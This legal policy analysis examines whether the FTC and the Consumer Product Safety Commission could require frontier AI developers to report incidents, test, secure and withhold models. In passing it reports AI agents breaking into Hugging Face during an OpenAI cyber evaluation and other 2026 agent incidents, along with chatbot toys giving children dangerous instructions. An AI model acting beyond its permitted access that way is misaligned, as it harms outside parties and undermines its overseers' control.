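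- **Free speech.** The FTC regulates commercial speech, and a developer could describe its framework as a contribution to a policy debate. This would be much less convincing if the company also cited the framework in sales material.

Materiality should not be hard to show when a company makes an express claim, because the FTC presumes that such claims are material. A bank choosing a model to handle customer accounts may well care whether the developer has tested it.

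Public commitments could work the same way. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews. Zweifel-Keegan argued in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC can enforce such commitments. That is probably right if a company repeats them to customers, but a company that breaks a promise to the President has not necessarily misled a consumer.

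The current FTC already favors holding companies to their promises. Its policy statement, proposed on July 1, 2026, focuses on what companies claim about their chatbots, according to Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’*. For example, a company could face action for promising neutrality while deliberately steering answers toward one political side. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* objected that the FTC has no test to separate an honest mistake from deliberate steering. It would be much easier to prove that a company skipped a promised safety test, since internal records would usually show whether the test took place.

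A developer that makes no safety claims generally does not deceive anyone by failing to test. Omitting information can be deceptive, however, if it makes a claim misleading, as when a developer advertises good test results and leaves out the alarming ones. Deception law therefore gives companies a reason to make fewer or vaguer safety promises, and it puts the developers that sound most careful at the greatest legal risk. Customers and state laws may counter this incentive by requiring published frameworks, but section 5 does not require them.

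### How settlements can create duties

Data security is the best example of the FTC building detailed duties from section 5. Since the early 2000s the agency has accused dozens of companies of careless security, and most have accepted consent orders, which are settlements with the force of an FTC order. Lawyers read these orders as a guide to what the FTC expects, even though each one binds only the company that accepted it.

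The hotel company Wyndham challenged this approach after hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment card data of more than 600,000 customers. It argued that the FTC had never told businesses what security section 5 required. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit disagreed in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). It said that Wyndham needed only fair notice that its conduct could violate the statute, and that the cost-benefit test in section 5(n) gave it that notice, especially after the second break-in. The court also said that the hackers' crimes did not excuse the company, because the harm was foreseeable.

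A developer that ignored an earlier incident, or skipped a test all its competitors run, would probably also lose a fair notice argument. A developer would have a stronger argument if its model caused harm in a way nobody in the industry had anticipated.

LabMD won its case on a different point, the vagueness of the FTC's order. An employee had installed a file-sharing program that exposed a file with data on about 9,300 patients, and the FTC ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security program. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit assumed that the poor security was unfair but threw out the order as unenforceable because it didn't specify what the company had to do. A court can't fairly punish a company for disobeying an order that vague. An order to make a model "reasonably safe" would have the same flaw, but an order to run a named set of tests and give the results to an outside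 assessor might survive.

The FTC responded to *LabMD* by writing more specific measures into its consent orders, such as access controls, encryption and yearly staff training. Many orders also require regular outside assessments for 20 years.

Some orders even require a company to delete a model. In 2021, the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had allegedly misled users about facial recognition and kept photos from accounts that users had closed. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them. This remedy deprives a company of what it gained from data that it wrongly used or kept. Applying it to a model that was trained lawfully but has dangerous capabilities would extend it well beyond that use.

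The four sample duties look quite different depending on whether the developer agrees to them.

| Duty | If the developer settles | If the developer fights the order |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Easy to include; recent data security orders already require notice of breaches | Probably valid if the reports relate to the violation |
| Test | Possible, with an outside assessor | Possible if the order names the tests |
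| Secure | Standard in data security orders | Valid only with specific measures |
| Withhold | Possible, as the deletion orders show | Difficult, unless the release itself is the unlawful practice |

Settlements can therefore include many requirements that a court might not uphold. But the FTC needs a plausible violation to obtain one, and a company that expects to win in court has little reason to sign.

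### When a customer misuses the model

The FTC can sometimes hold a company liable for giving someone else the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. It made this claim in 2024 against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate customer reviews and had produced hundreds or even thousands for some users. Rytr accepted a consent order that banned it from offering the review service. Two Republican commissioners, including Andrew Ferguson, dissented.

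A year later, with Ferguson as chairman, the agency canceled the settlement. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* listed three situations in which the theory can apply: a supplier provides deceptive marketing material, a product is inherently deceptive, or a supplier knows or has reason to know that the buyer will use the product to violate section 5. Rytr fit none of them. Its service had legitimate uses, such as drafting an honest review, and the complaint didn't allege that anyone had published a fake review or that Rytr knew of any deceptive use. The unfairness claim also failed, because the complaint didn't show that injury was likely or that it outweighed the tool's benefits.

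The same reasoning would protect most frontier developers, since a general-purpose model has many legitimate uses. A developer would be more exposed to enforcement if it had identified a customer running a scam and kept serving them. The theory also seems to require that the customer violate section 5, a requirement that fits consumer fraud but not sabotage or terrorism.

Incidents involving a developer's own agents are different, because no customer stands between the developer and the harm. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reported Ferguson's view that agents are tools and that the developers who instruct them would be liable. He also suggested that the FTC, which has authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches, could use that authority against AI developers. That authority could support part of the reporting duty, though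 mainly as a duty to tell the people affected.

### The 2026 inquiry

The FTC opened the investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30 (CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). It covers the whole industry and includes METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyze incidents with their agents (Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*, 2026). Its legal basis is section 5. A senior official said it was looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers (ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

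On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands (a kind of subpoena) of about 50 pages each. The demands cover documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC is considering deception as well as unfairness. On October 26, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands.

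By November 4, the FTC had announced no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae. When it confirmed the inquiry, the FTC did not say whether it had found a violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The inquiry may still affect developers' behavior. Anthropic warned potential investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

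The FTC issues these demands in investigations and uses section 6(b) orders to study industries. In January 2024, it sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships, and gave them 45 days to answer. On October 28, 2026, it sent orders about personalized pricing to nine companies, and also gave them 45 days. A recipient has to answer, but it can first petition the FTC to limit or quash the order (National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026)).

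The FTC could use 6(b) orders to ask every frontier developer for its past incidents, test results and security practices. Section 6(b) allows for annual as well as special reports, so the FTC could ask again each year. Section 6(b) is less suited to a standing duty to report every new incident within 72 hours, and the FTC could not use it to make a developer run a new test.

### Limits on money and penalties

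Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC ask a court for an injunction, and for decades the agency also used it to recover money for consumers. The Supreme Court unanimously ended this practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender that a lower court had ordered to pay about $1.27 billion. The Court held that section 13(b) allows courts to order a company to stop unlawful conduct, but not to repay consumers.

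The FTC can still seek refunds under section 19, but without a rule violation it must first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Knowingly lying about a safety test might meet that standard, but carelessly releasing a model probably would not.

The FTC generally cannot seek civil penalties for a first violation of section 5. It can seek them if a company breaks a final order, knowingly violates a rule on unfair or deceptive practices, or knowingly repeats conduct that the agency condemned in an earlier order against someone else. The earlier order cannot be a consent order, so a settlement with OpenAI would not expose Anthropic to penalties for doing the same thing.

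Section 5 sets a maximum civil penalty of $10,000 for each violation of an FTC order, which inflation adjustments have raised above $50,000. The total can be very large. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over alleged violations of a 2012 privacy order. A frontier developer might pay little in its first settlement, but the resulting order would expose it to much larger penalties for a second failure.

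### Presidential control of the FTC

Congress gave the FTC five commissioners, whom the President could remove only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners in 2025 anyway, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court held that the FTC exercises executive power, so the President must be able to remove its commissioners at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the commissioners' protection from removal.

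The ruling does not change what section 5 covers, but it gives the President much more control over how the FTC uses it. A President could press the commissioners to investigate a particular developer, to leave one alone, or to cancel a settlement. Before the ruling, the FTC had already cancelled the Rytr order after the White House issued a plan telling it to review orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". Ferguson now also helps lead a presidential AI task force and reports to Trump in that role (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

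At the start of December 2026 the FTC had two members, both Republicans, and the Senate was considering a third (Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*). Two votes had been enough to cancel the Rytr order. Section 5(b) lets the Commission reopen an order whenever it believes the public interest requires doing so, so a developer that accepted 20 years of outside audits could ask a friendlier Commission to end them early.

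## Trade regulation rules: the FTC's route to binding rules for a whole industry

A settlement with one AI developer does not bind its competitors. To bind all frontier developers at once, the FTC would have to make a trade regulation rule under section 18 of the FTC Act, which lets the agency "define with specificity" acts or practices that are unfair or deceptive and add requirements to prevent them. Anyone who breaks such a rule also violates section 5, unless the rule provides otherwise.

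Congress enacted section 18 in 1975 as part of the Magnuson-Moss Act and required the FTC to follow a much more demanding procedure than most agencies do. It added more steps in 1980, after the FTC's ambitious proposals had angered many industries.

### From advance notice to court review

| Step | What the FTC must do | Ordinary notice and comment |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Describe the problem, its aims and possible alternatives, and invite responses | No such step |
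| Notice to Congress | Send the advance notice to the House and Senate commerce committees, and the proposed rule 30 days before publication | No such step |
| Prevalence | Have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent | No such step |
| Proposed rule | Publish the exact text, any alternatives and the reasons | A description of the subjects and issues is enough |
| Preliminary analysis | Analyze the benefits and adverse effects of the proposal and of each alternative | No such step |
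| Informal hearing | Hear interested people orally, with cross-examination on important disputed facts | Written comments are enough |
| Final rule | Publish a final analysis and a statement on prevalence, unfairness or deception, and economic effects | A concise statement of basis and purpose |
| Court review | Have substantial evidence in the record | Avoid arbitrary action and legal error |

The prevalence requirement limits what the FTC can regulate, as well as how fast. The agency has to show that companies are already doing what it wants to ban, either by pointing to cease-and-desist orders it has already issued against the practice or by citing other information that indicates "a widespread pattern". Most agencies can write a rule against a harm that has never happened, if their statute covers it.

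A hearing officer runs the hearing and recommends a decision. The FTC decides which disputed facts are important enough for cross-examination, and it can set time limits, require parties with similar interests to share a representative, or question witnesses on the parties' behalf. If these limits prevent the disclosure of an important fact, a court can set aside the rule.

Opponents then have 60 days to petition a federal appeals court. The court considers the usual objections and also whether substantial evidence in the rulemaking record supports the rule. The FTC can't easily fix a thin record later, so it has to collect its evidence before it issues the rule.

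The FTC's *Revisions to Rules of Practice* (2021) removed some steps that the agency had imposed on itself, but left the statute's requirements in place. Staff no longer had to publish a report with recommendations and take comments on it for at least 60 days. According to ANA (2024), the FTC also ended appeals from the hearing officer's rulings because the commissioners would now choose the disputed issues. The revised procedures were still in force for a set of hearings in early 2024, but they are easy to reverse because an agency can generally change its internal procedures without public comment.

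### How long the rules have taken

In *It’s Time to Remove the “Mossified” Procedures for FTC Rulemaking*, Jeffrey Lubbers (2015) measured how long the FTC took to issue rules under different procedures, counting from the first proposal, or from the advance notice where the law required one.

| Procedure | Number | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Rules outside Magnuson-Moss, mostly from before 1975 | 10 | 2.94 years |
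| New rules under Magnuson-Moss | 7 | 5.57 years |
| Amendments under Magnuson-Moss | 9 | 5.26 years |
| Rules for which Congress allowed ordinary notice and comment | 12 | 287 days |

The slowest new rules, on consumer credit and used cars, each took almost nine years, and the staff's record for the consumer credit rule ran to about 500,000 pages. Six other proceedings lasted an average of at least 8.66 years and produced no rule.

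These figures probably overstate how much of the delay came from the procedure. In the twelve quick rulemakings, Congress had already chosen the subject and often much of the policy. Under Magnuson-Moss, the FTC was mostly pursuing its own ideas against organized opposition, and some of the slowest proceedings continued through the change of leadership under President Reagan. Before the 1980 amendments, the agency issued a home insulation rule in 647 days and an eyeglasses rule in 868.

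The FTC also finished two recent rules quickly. It took about 26 months, from December 2021 to March 2024, to ban scammers from impersonating governments and businesses, and about 21 months, from November 2022 to August 2024, to ban fake reviews. The agency had plenty of evidence because it had fought both practices for years, and they were so plainly dishonest that few opponents would defend the conduct itself.

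When the FTC finished its impersonation rule, it proposed extending the rule to companies that supply tools they know, or have reason to know, a customer will use for impersonation. The agency named AI platforms as an example. Such a rule might make a developer cut off a scammer, but it would not require the developer to test a model before release.

### The click-to-cancel rule

The FTC had much more trouble with a rule on subscriptions. Its 1973 rule covered only plans like book-of-the-month clubs, and in October 2019 the agency issued an advance notice about updating it. The commissioners adopted the final version in 2024 by three votes to two. It covered almost all recurring subscriptions and required sellers to make canceling at least as easy as signing up.

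The FTC needs a preliminary regulatory analysis for an amendment only if it expects an annual effect on the economy of at least $100 million. In the rulemaking reviewed in the Eighth Circuit's *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, the agency estimated a smaller effect and skipped the analysis. According to the opinion, the judge who ran the informal hearing disagreed with that estimate. The agency had counted 106,000 affected businesses. Even at the lowest hourly rates for lawyers and web developers, costs would pass $100 million unless each business needed fewer than 23 hours of help, which the judge thought unrealistic. A cable industry group put the cost at $12 million to $25 million for each major operator.

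The FTC published a final analysis with the rule but never did the preliminary one. On July 8, 2025, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Eighth Circuit vacated it. The court held that the final analysis could not replace the preliminary one, which is a separate requirement, as Mayer Brown's *Click-to-Cancelled! Eighth Circuit Vacates Federal Trade Commission’s Revised Negative Option Rule* (2025) explains. The court did not decide whether the rule was specific enough or whether the FTC had proved prevalence.

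In January 2025, the Fifth Circuit had vacated an FTC rule on car sales for a similar reason. The agency had not issued an advance notice, which its own regulations required. That omission was enough to vacate the rule, though the car dealers had also challenged its cost-benefit analysis, according to Justia's *National Automobile Assoc v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025).

In March 2026, the FTC restarted its rulemaking on subscriptions with a new advance notice. It had received more than 100,000 complaints in five years (Mondaq, *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking*, 2026). It still asked for figures on enrollments, cancellation times and spending on unused subscriptions to help it decide whether the practices are prevalent (Kelley Drye, *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding*, 2026). An AI rule would have far fewer complaints to support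 it.

### Section 6(g) and the noncompete rule

The FTC has also tried to avoid Magnuson-Moss. Section 6(g) of the FTC Act lets the agency make "rules and regulations" to carry out the Act. In *National Petroleum Refiners Association v. FTC* (1973), a federal appeals court in Washington agreed that this power includes making binding rules, and upheld a requirement to post octane ratings on gas pumps.

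Two years later, Congress made section 18 the FTC's only authority for issuing rules on unfair or deceptive practices. It did not change whatever authority the FTC had to make rules on unfair methods of competition. In its first hundred years, the FTC issued only one substantive competition rule, in 1968, and apparently never enforced it.

In April 2024 the FTC relied on section 6(g) to ban nearly all noncompete agreements, which stop employees from moving to a competitor. The agency estimated that about 30 million workers had signed one. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect. The court held that section 6(g) covers the FTC's internal procedures and gives it no power to make binding competition rules. A Pennsylvania court had read the section more broadly a month earlier, but the FTC dropped its appeals in September 2025 and accepted the Texas ruling.

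The Texas court's reading would probably prevail today. TechFreedom (2021), a technology policy group, had already quoted the administrative law scholar Richard Pierce calling the 1973 decision "laughable" by modern standards. *Loper Bright* makes that decision even harder to defend.

An AI safety rule would fit section 6(g) especially badly. The FTC would have to argue that a developer that skips safety tests competes unfairly because it saves money and reaches customers sooner. That argument has some truth, but the rule's purpose would be to protect the public from the model. A court could easily decide that the agency was trying to get around section 18.

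### Writing a rule on untested frontier models

Suppose the FTC uses section 18 to propose a rule that makes it unfair to release a frontier model without a documented evaluation for dangerous capabilities. Under that rule, the developer would have to test whether the model can break into computer systems or carry out large-scale fraud, record the methods and results, and show them to the agency on request. The developer wouldn't need anyone's approval to release the model.

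The rule would have to identify the unfair practice, not just list what developers must do. In 1979 an appeals court set aside an FTC rule on vocational schools because it prescribed remedies, such as refunds for students who dropped out, without properly defining the practices that made them necessary. For AI, the agency could define the practice as releasing a model without taking reasonable steps to check whether criminals could use it to cause serious consumer losses. The rule could then require the documented evaluation as a way to prevent that practice. The practice would also have to meet the unfairness test.

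Section 18 also bars the FTC from making rules about the development and use of "standards and certification activities". The agency could probably require AI developers to run an evaluation, but it would have a much weaker legal basis for telling outside evaluators how to certify a model.

A similar rule, if carefully drafted, could require incident reports or protection of model weights. It could do little to impose the duty to withhold a model when ordered to, because that duty concerns a single named model.

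### Proving prevalence with a handful of developers

Suppose five frontier developers released 20 models in a year, and the FTC found that two of the developers had released three models between them without a documented evaluation. That is 40 percent of the developers but 15 percent of the releases. The agency could argue that section 18 requires the practice to be prevalent but doesn't require many companies to engage in it, and that each release reached millions of people. The developers would argue that three releases aren't a widespread pattern. No court has settled how to measure prevalence in an industry this small.

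There may be no frontier developers that skip safety tests. Leading developers usually publish safety results with their major models, and the exceptions are ambiguous. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one in August, but the delay doesn't show that xAI had failed to run tests. To find out, the FTC would need internal records, which it could request from every frontier developer under section 6(b).

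The incidents of 2026 would be of limited help to the FTC. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, which would support the injury part of the case by showing that AI agents can cause real harm outside the company. But because the break-in happened during an evaluation, it is hardly evidence that OpenAI releases models without evaluating them.

These incidents would better support a different rule, against running dangerous tests without adequate containment. OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents with their agents in 2026, and the FTC's current inquiry could supply the records. Two companies are a small sample, but the evidence would at least concern the practice the rule bans. The FTC would still have to show harm to consumers.

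Cease-and-desist orders are the other way to prove prevalence, so the FTC could bring several cases first and write a rule afterwards. This has become riskier since March 2026, when the Fifth Circuit vacated an order against Intuit over advertisements for "free" tax software. Judge Edith Jones (2026), in *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, compared deceptive advertising claims to traditional fraud suits and held that they belong in federal court, not before the FTC's own judge. An unfairness case about an untested model is less like fraud, but a developer could compare it to a negligence suit and make the same argument. Consent orders would avoid the problem if developers were willing to sign them.

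It is also unclear how closely a court would examine the FTC's finding. Section 18 bars courts from reviewing the contents of the statement that accompanies a rule, which include the prevalence finding. In the subscription case, business groups argued that courts can still review prevalence because it is a condition of the FTC's power to make a rule (the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Petitioners Reply Brief Custom Communications Inc. v. FTC Eighth Circuit*). That seems the better reading, since the condition would otherwise have little effect. An agency shouldn't count on a court accepting a weak finding.

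### The analysis, the hearing and a timetable

The FTC would have to prepare a preliminary analysis even if the AI rule cost little, because the $100 million exemption applies only to amendments. The analysis would compare the rule with alternatives, such as voluntary guidance or a duty to tell customers whether anyone had tested the model. Nobody can estimate the value of preventing a rare cyberattack with much confidence. But the FTC Act generally bars courts from reviewing the quality of these analyses, while letting them overturn a rule if the agency failed entirely to prepare one. The FTC would therefore face much less legal risk if it published an analysis with wide ranges than if it published none.

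At the hearing, developers would probably dispute how well evaluations predict misuse and how much each week of delay costs, and their lawyers might cross-examine the FTC's experts on both. The agency must also make submissions and the hearing transcript public, which is awkward if the best evidence that a model is dangerous includes instructions for an attack. The FTC could rely on summaries, but developers might complain that they couldn't test the evidence.

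The following estimate assumes that work starts in January 2027.

| Stage | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence from developers | 6 months | 12 months |
| Advance notice to proposed rule | 9 months | 18 months |
| Proposed rule to end of hearing | 7 months | 15 months |
| Hearing to final rule | 6 months | 12 months |
| Court challenge | 9 months | 18 months |
| Total | 37 months | 75 months |

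In the fast column, the rulemaking takes about as long as it did for the fake review rule, and the litigation takes about as long as it did for the click-to-cancel rule. The FTC issues the rule around May 2029 and wins in court in early 2030. In the slow column, the FTC issues the rule in late 2031 and the litigation ends in 2033. Even the slow column is a little faster than the average Lubbers found for new Magnuson-Moss rules. The rule could take effect during the litigation unless the court or the agency suspended it.

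Both schedules run past January 2029, when a new presidential term begins. The new President's commissioners could stop the proceeding before it produced a rule.

### What the FTC would get for the effort

The main advantage is that Congress has clearly given the FTC power to make binding rules about unfair practices. A developer could still argue that an AI rule exceeds that power, but a duty to test and keep records is a fairly modest use of an authority the agency has had since 1975. The testing rule would also bind developers that have made no safety promises, which deception law mostly does not do.

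A rule also allows penalties for a first offense if the FTC shows that the company knew, or clearly should have known, that its conduct broke the rule. The maximum was $53,088 per violation in 2025, and a continuing failure counts as a new violation each day. If a developer kept an untested model on sale for 100 days, the maximum would be about $5.3 million, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. If each of 10,000 customers counted as a separate violation, it would be about $531 million. The FTC should therefore define a single violation in the rule, though a court would still consider the company's culpability and ability to pay when setting the penalty. A rule would also make refunds for consumers easier to obtain.

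The hearing itself would require developers to defend their claims about testing in public, and Congress could use the record to write a better statute. Repealing a trade regulation rule requires the same procedure as making one, so the FTC can't repeal one quietly. But it can exempt a company through ordinary notice and comment if it finds that applying the rule to that company isn't necessary, so a Commission friendly to developers could weaken the rule more easily than repeal it.

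Opponents of FTC rulemaking often point to the 1970s, when the agency proposed 16 rules within 12 months. According to a summary from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, these proposals lacked clear legal theories and systematic evidence. The FTC eventually abandoned most of them, and at one point Congress refused to fund the agency. A single well-supported AI rule would be much less provocative, but the advance notice to Congress would give developers an early chance to lobby against it.

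The FTC's current leadership would also have to want such a rule. Chairman Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that the FTC protects consumers more by winning cases in court than by spending years on a rule, and he voted against the click-to-cancel rule. The FTC has since begun work on rules on subscriptions and rental housing fees, so he evidently doesn't oppose all rulemaking, but both subjects have a much longer history of consumer complaints than untested AI models.

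Even a rule that survived could soon be out of date. If it listed particular tests, developers might be running obsolete ones within a year or two, and the FTC would have to go through Magnuson-Moss again to change the list. The fastest amendment in Lubbers's data, which concerned the advertised power of home stereo amplifiers, took 897 days even though nobody asked for a hearing. The FTC could instead require tests for broad categories of harm, but a court might find such a rule too vague.

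## Whether an AI model is a consumer product

While the FTC polices how companies treat consumers, the much smaller Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) polices the products they buy, from cribs to lawn mowers. Under the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), it can set safety standards, ban products, require companies to report hazards and order recalls. These powers match the four sample duties fairly well, but they apply only to a "consumer product".

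### "Any article, or component part thereof"

A consumer product is an article, or part of one, that a company produces or distributes either for sale to a consumer or for a consumer's personal use, consumption or enjoyment. The consumer may use it in or around a home, at a school, in recreation "or otherwise", so the place hardly matters. A free article for personal use also counts.

The main difficulty is the word "article", which the Act does not define. In 1972 most people would have taken it to mean a physical thing, and under *Loper Bright* a statute's meaning is fixed at enactment. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a 1930 trade law means material things and excludes digital files sent over the internet. That decision was 2–1 and concerned a different statute, but a developer would probably cite it first. The CPSC could answer that Congress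 was worried about complex products whose risks users can't anticipate, which describes a language model well. But that argument is about the Act's purpose, and it does little to show that "article" meant more than physical things in 1972.

The Act excludes tobacco, motor vehicles, pesticides, guns and ammunition, aircraft, boats, drugs, medical devices, cosmetics and food, but it does not exclude software by name. A broader exclusion covers any article that companies do not customarily make or distribute for consumers, which would include most industrial tools.

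| Case | Is there an article? | Is it for consumers? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot that runs a model | Yes, the robot | Yes | Covered, probably including a model installed in it |
| Toy with a built-in chatbot | Yes, the toy | Yes | Toy covered; a model on a remote server is doubtful |
| Downloadable model | Doubtful, since it is a file | Depends on the model | Probably not covered |
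| Model reached through a website or programming interface | Probably not | Website often, interface mostly not | Very probably not covered |

The robot is the easy case because if its model makes it drop a pan of boiling water on someone, the CPSC can treat the fault as a defect in the robot. Software faults have led to recalls before. In 2014, Nest recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because a feature that let owners silence them with a wave could delay the alarm. The company disabled the feature with a software update.

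The toy is a harder case because its model may run outside it. *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* (Bacon, 2025) describes Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bear told researchers where to find dangerous objects and talked about sex. OpenAI suspended the bear's maker, which withdrew the bear and then reintroduced it within weeks. The CPSC could argue that the model is part of the toy because the toy can't talk without it. OpenAI could reply that the model is no more part of the toy than a telephone network is part of a telephone. The agency could avoid this dispute by recalling the bear, but the model would remain available to everyone else.

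The best argument that a downloadable model is an article is that a disc containing the same file would be one, and the law shouldn't depend on how the file is delivered. Even if it is an article, a model that needs a data center to run is not customarily made for consumers. A small model designed for laptops is more likely to qualify as a consumer product. A recall could stop new downloads, but it couldn't retrieve the copies people already have.

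Frontier developers mostly sell access to their models, which is how most people use them. The customer sends a question and gets an answer, but the weights never leave the developer's servers, so it is hard to identify an article that the developer has distributed. The Act therefore fits this use poorly, and a model that a company uses only internally is even further from its definition of a consumer product.

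### Chatbots as products in state liability suits

Some courts have called a chatbot a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed the ruling.

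*Garcia* does not settle the federal definition, because the judge was applying Florida law. Judges largely created product liability law, and they can extend it to things that resemble products. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, defines products as tangible property but allows for other items, such as electricity, if companies distribute them in a similar way. The CPSC can't extend its authority by analogy, because the federal definition requires a consumer product to be an "article". That definition also determines whether an agency can regulate an industry, rather than who pays for one injury, as in a liability suit.

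State law isn't uniform either. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey's product liability statute. *Garcia* mainly helps the CPSC by showing that a court can separate an app's design from its speech.

### Which injuries count

The Act defines "risk of injury" as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, but it doesn't define "unreasonable". In a 1980 case about lawn mowers, a federal appeals court weighed the severity and likelihood of the injury against the harm the regulation would do to manufacturers and consumers. Rare disasters fit this test more easily than the FTC's requirement that injury be "likely", because a very severe injury can make up for a low probability.

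**Self-harm.** In January 2026, three senators urged the CPSC to protect children from AI toys, in a letter reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*. A month later, the agency's acting chairman told toy makers in a speech, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Feldman, 2026), that the agency is "not a content regulator" and has always dealt with physical injury. He said its power does not cover psychological harm, or physical harm that a product's "physical characteristics or operation" did not proximately cause.

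The statute is less clear than Feldman suggested. A suicide is a death, and the definition doesn't require a physical cause. A later Commission could adopt a broader reading, but it would have to explain why the agency had never used this power before. Courts count that kind of history against an agency under the major questions doctrine.

His test also leaves a gap. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* describes a toy called Miiloo that gave users detailed instructions for lighting matches. A child burned while following them would have a physical injury, and talking is arguably how the toy operates. Feldman said the agency's data showed no real-world injuries to children from AI in toys.

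Losing money or data in a cyberattack is not an injury under the Act. But an attack that shut down a hospital could kill people, and the Act protects the public as well as a product's owner.

A model that helps someone make a biological weapon clearly creates a risk of death. The CPSC regulates some products that people misuse, such as small magnets that children swallow, but a deliberate attack by an adult is very different. Congress also excluded guns and ammunition from the definition of a consumer product, which makes it harder to argue that Congress wanted the agency to control weapons.

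### Matching the powers to the four duties

Suppose that a model does count as a consumer product.

| Duty | Closest power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Hazard reports within 24 hours | Covers risks of injury, not theft of a model |
| Test | Testing and certification | Requires an existing safety rule for the product |
| Secure | Safety standard | Must reduce a risk of injury from the product |
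| Withhold | Ban, stop-sale order, recall or imminent hazard suit | Each needs findings, a hearing or a lawsuit |

The Act's reporting duty is already stricter than the sample one. A company must report "immediately" once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Regulations that the CPSC (1974) announced set the deadline at 24 hours. A company that is truly uncertain may first spend a reasonable time investigating, according to CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*.

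The testing power applies only where a safety rule exists. A manufacturer must certify that its product meets the applicable safety rules, and an independent laboratory must test children's products before they go on sale. Chatbot toys therefore already need independent testing, but only against the existing toy rules. Updates to the industry's toy standard can become mandatory, so an industry committee could probably add a test for whether toys give dangerous instructions faster than the CPSC could write one. None of this would give a federal evaluator early access to a frontier model.

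A safety standard can set performance requirements or require warnings. It could easily include a requirement that strangers can't take control of a household robot, but a requirement to protect model weights in a data center would be much harder to connect to an injury from the product.

The Act gives the CPSC unusually strong powers to withhold a product. The agency can ban a product by rule, even before anyone sells it, or, after a hearing, order a company to stop distributing it. In an emergency, it can sue in federal court over a product that poses an "imminent and unreasonable risk" of death, serious illness or severe injury. Once it has filed the suit and notified the manufacturer, it can order a halt to distribution without first holding a hearing or comparing costs and benefits. If the court disagrees about the danger, the agency must rescind the order. This emergency power comes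 close to the sample duty to withdraw a model within 24 hours.

A stop-sale order outside an emergency requires a "substantial product hazard", which means either a product defect or a violation of a safety rule. A developer could argue that a model capable of hacking isn't defective, since it works as intended.

### Voluntary standards and the window blind case

The CPSC must rely on a voluntary industry standard instead of writing its own if the standard would adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to follow it. If AI developers approved such a standard while the agency was writing a rule, the agency might have to stop. A standard the agency relies on still has some legal force, because companies must report products that fail to meet it.

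To issue a mandatory standard, the CPSC has to find that:

- the rule is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury and is in the public interest;
- any voluntary standard that companies have adopted would not reduce the risk enough, or too few of them would comply;
- the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs;
- no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk.

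A ban also requires a finding that no feasible standard would protect the public. Courts uphold these findings only if substantial evidence supports them. Unlike the FTC, the CPSC doesn't have to show that a practice is prevalent. But a CPSC standard applies only to products manufactured after it takes effect. A developer could argue that it manufactured its model when it finished training, and that a new standard would therefore affect only later models.

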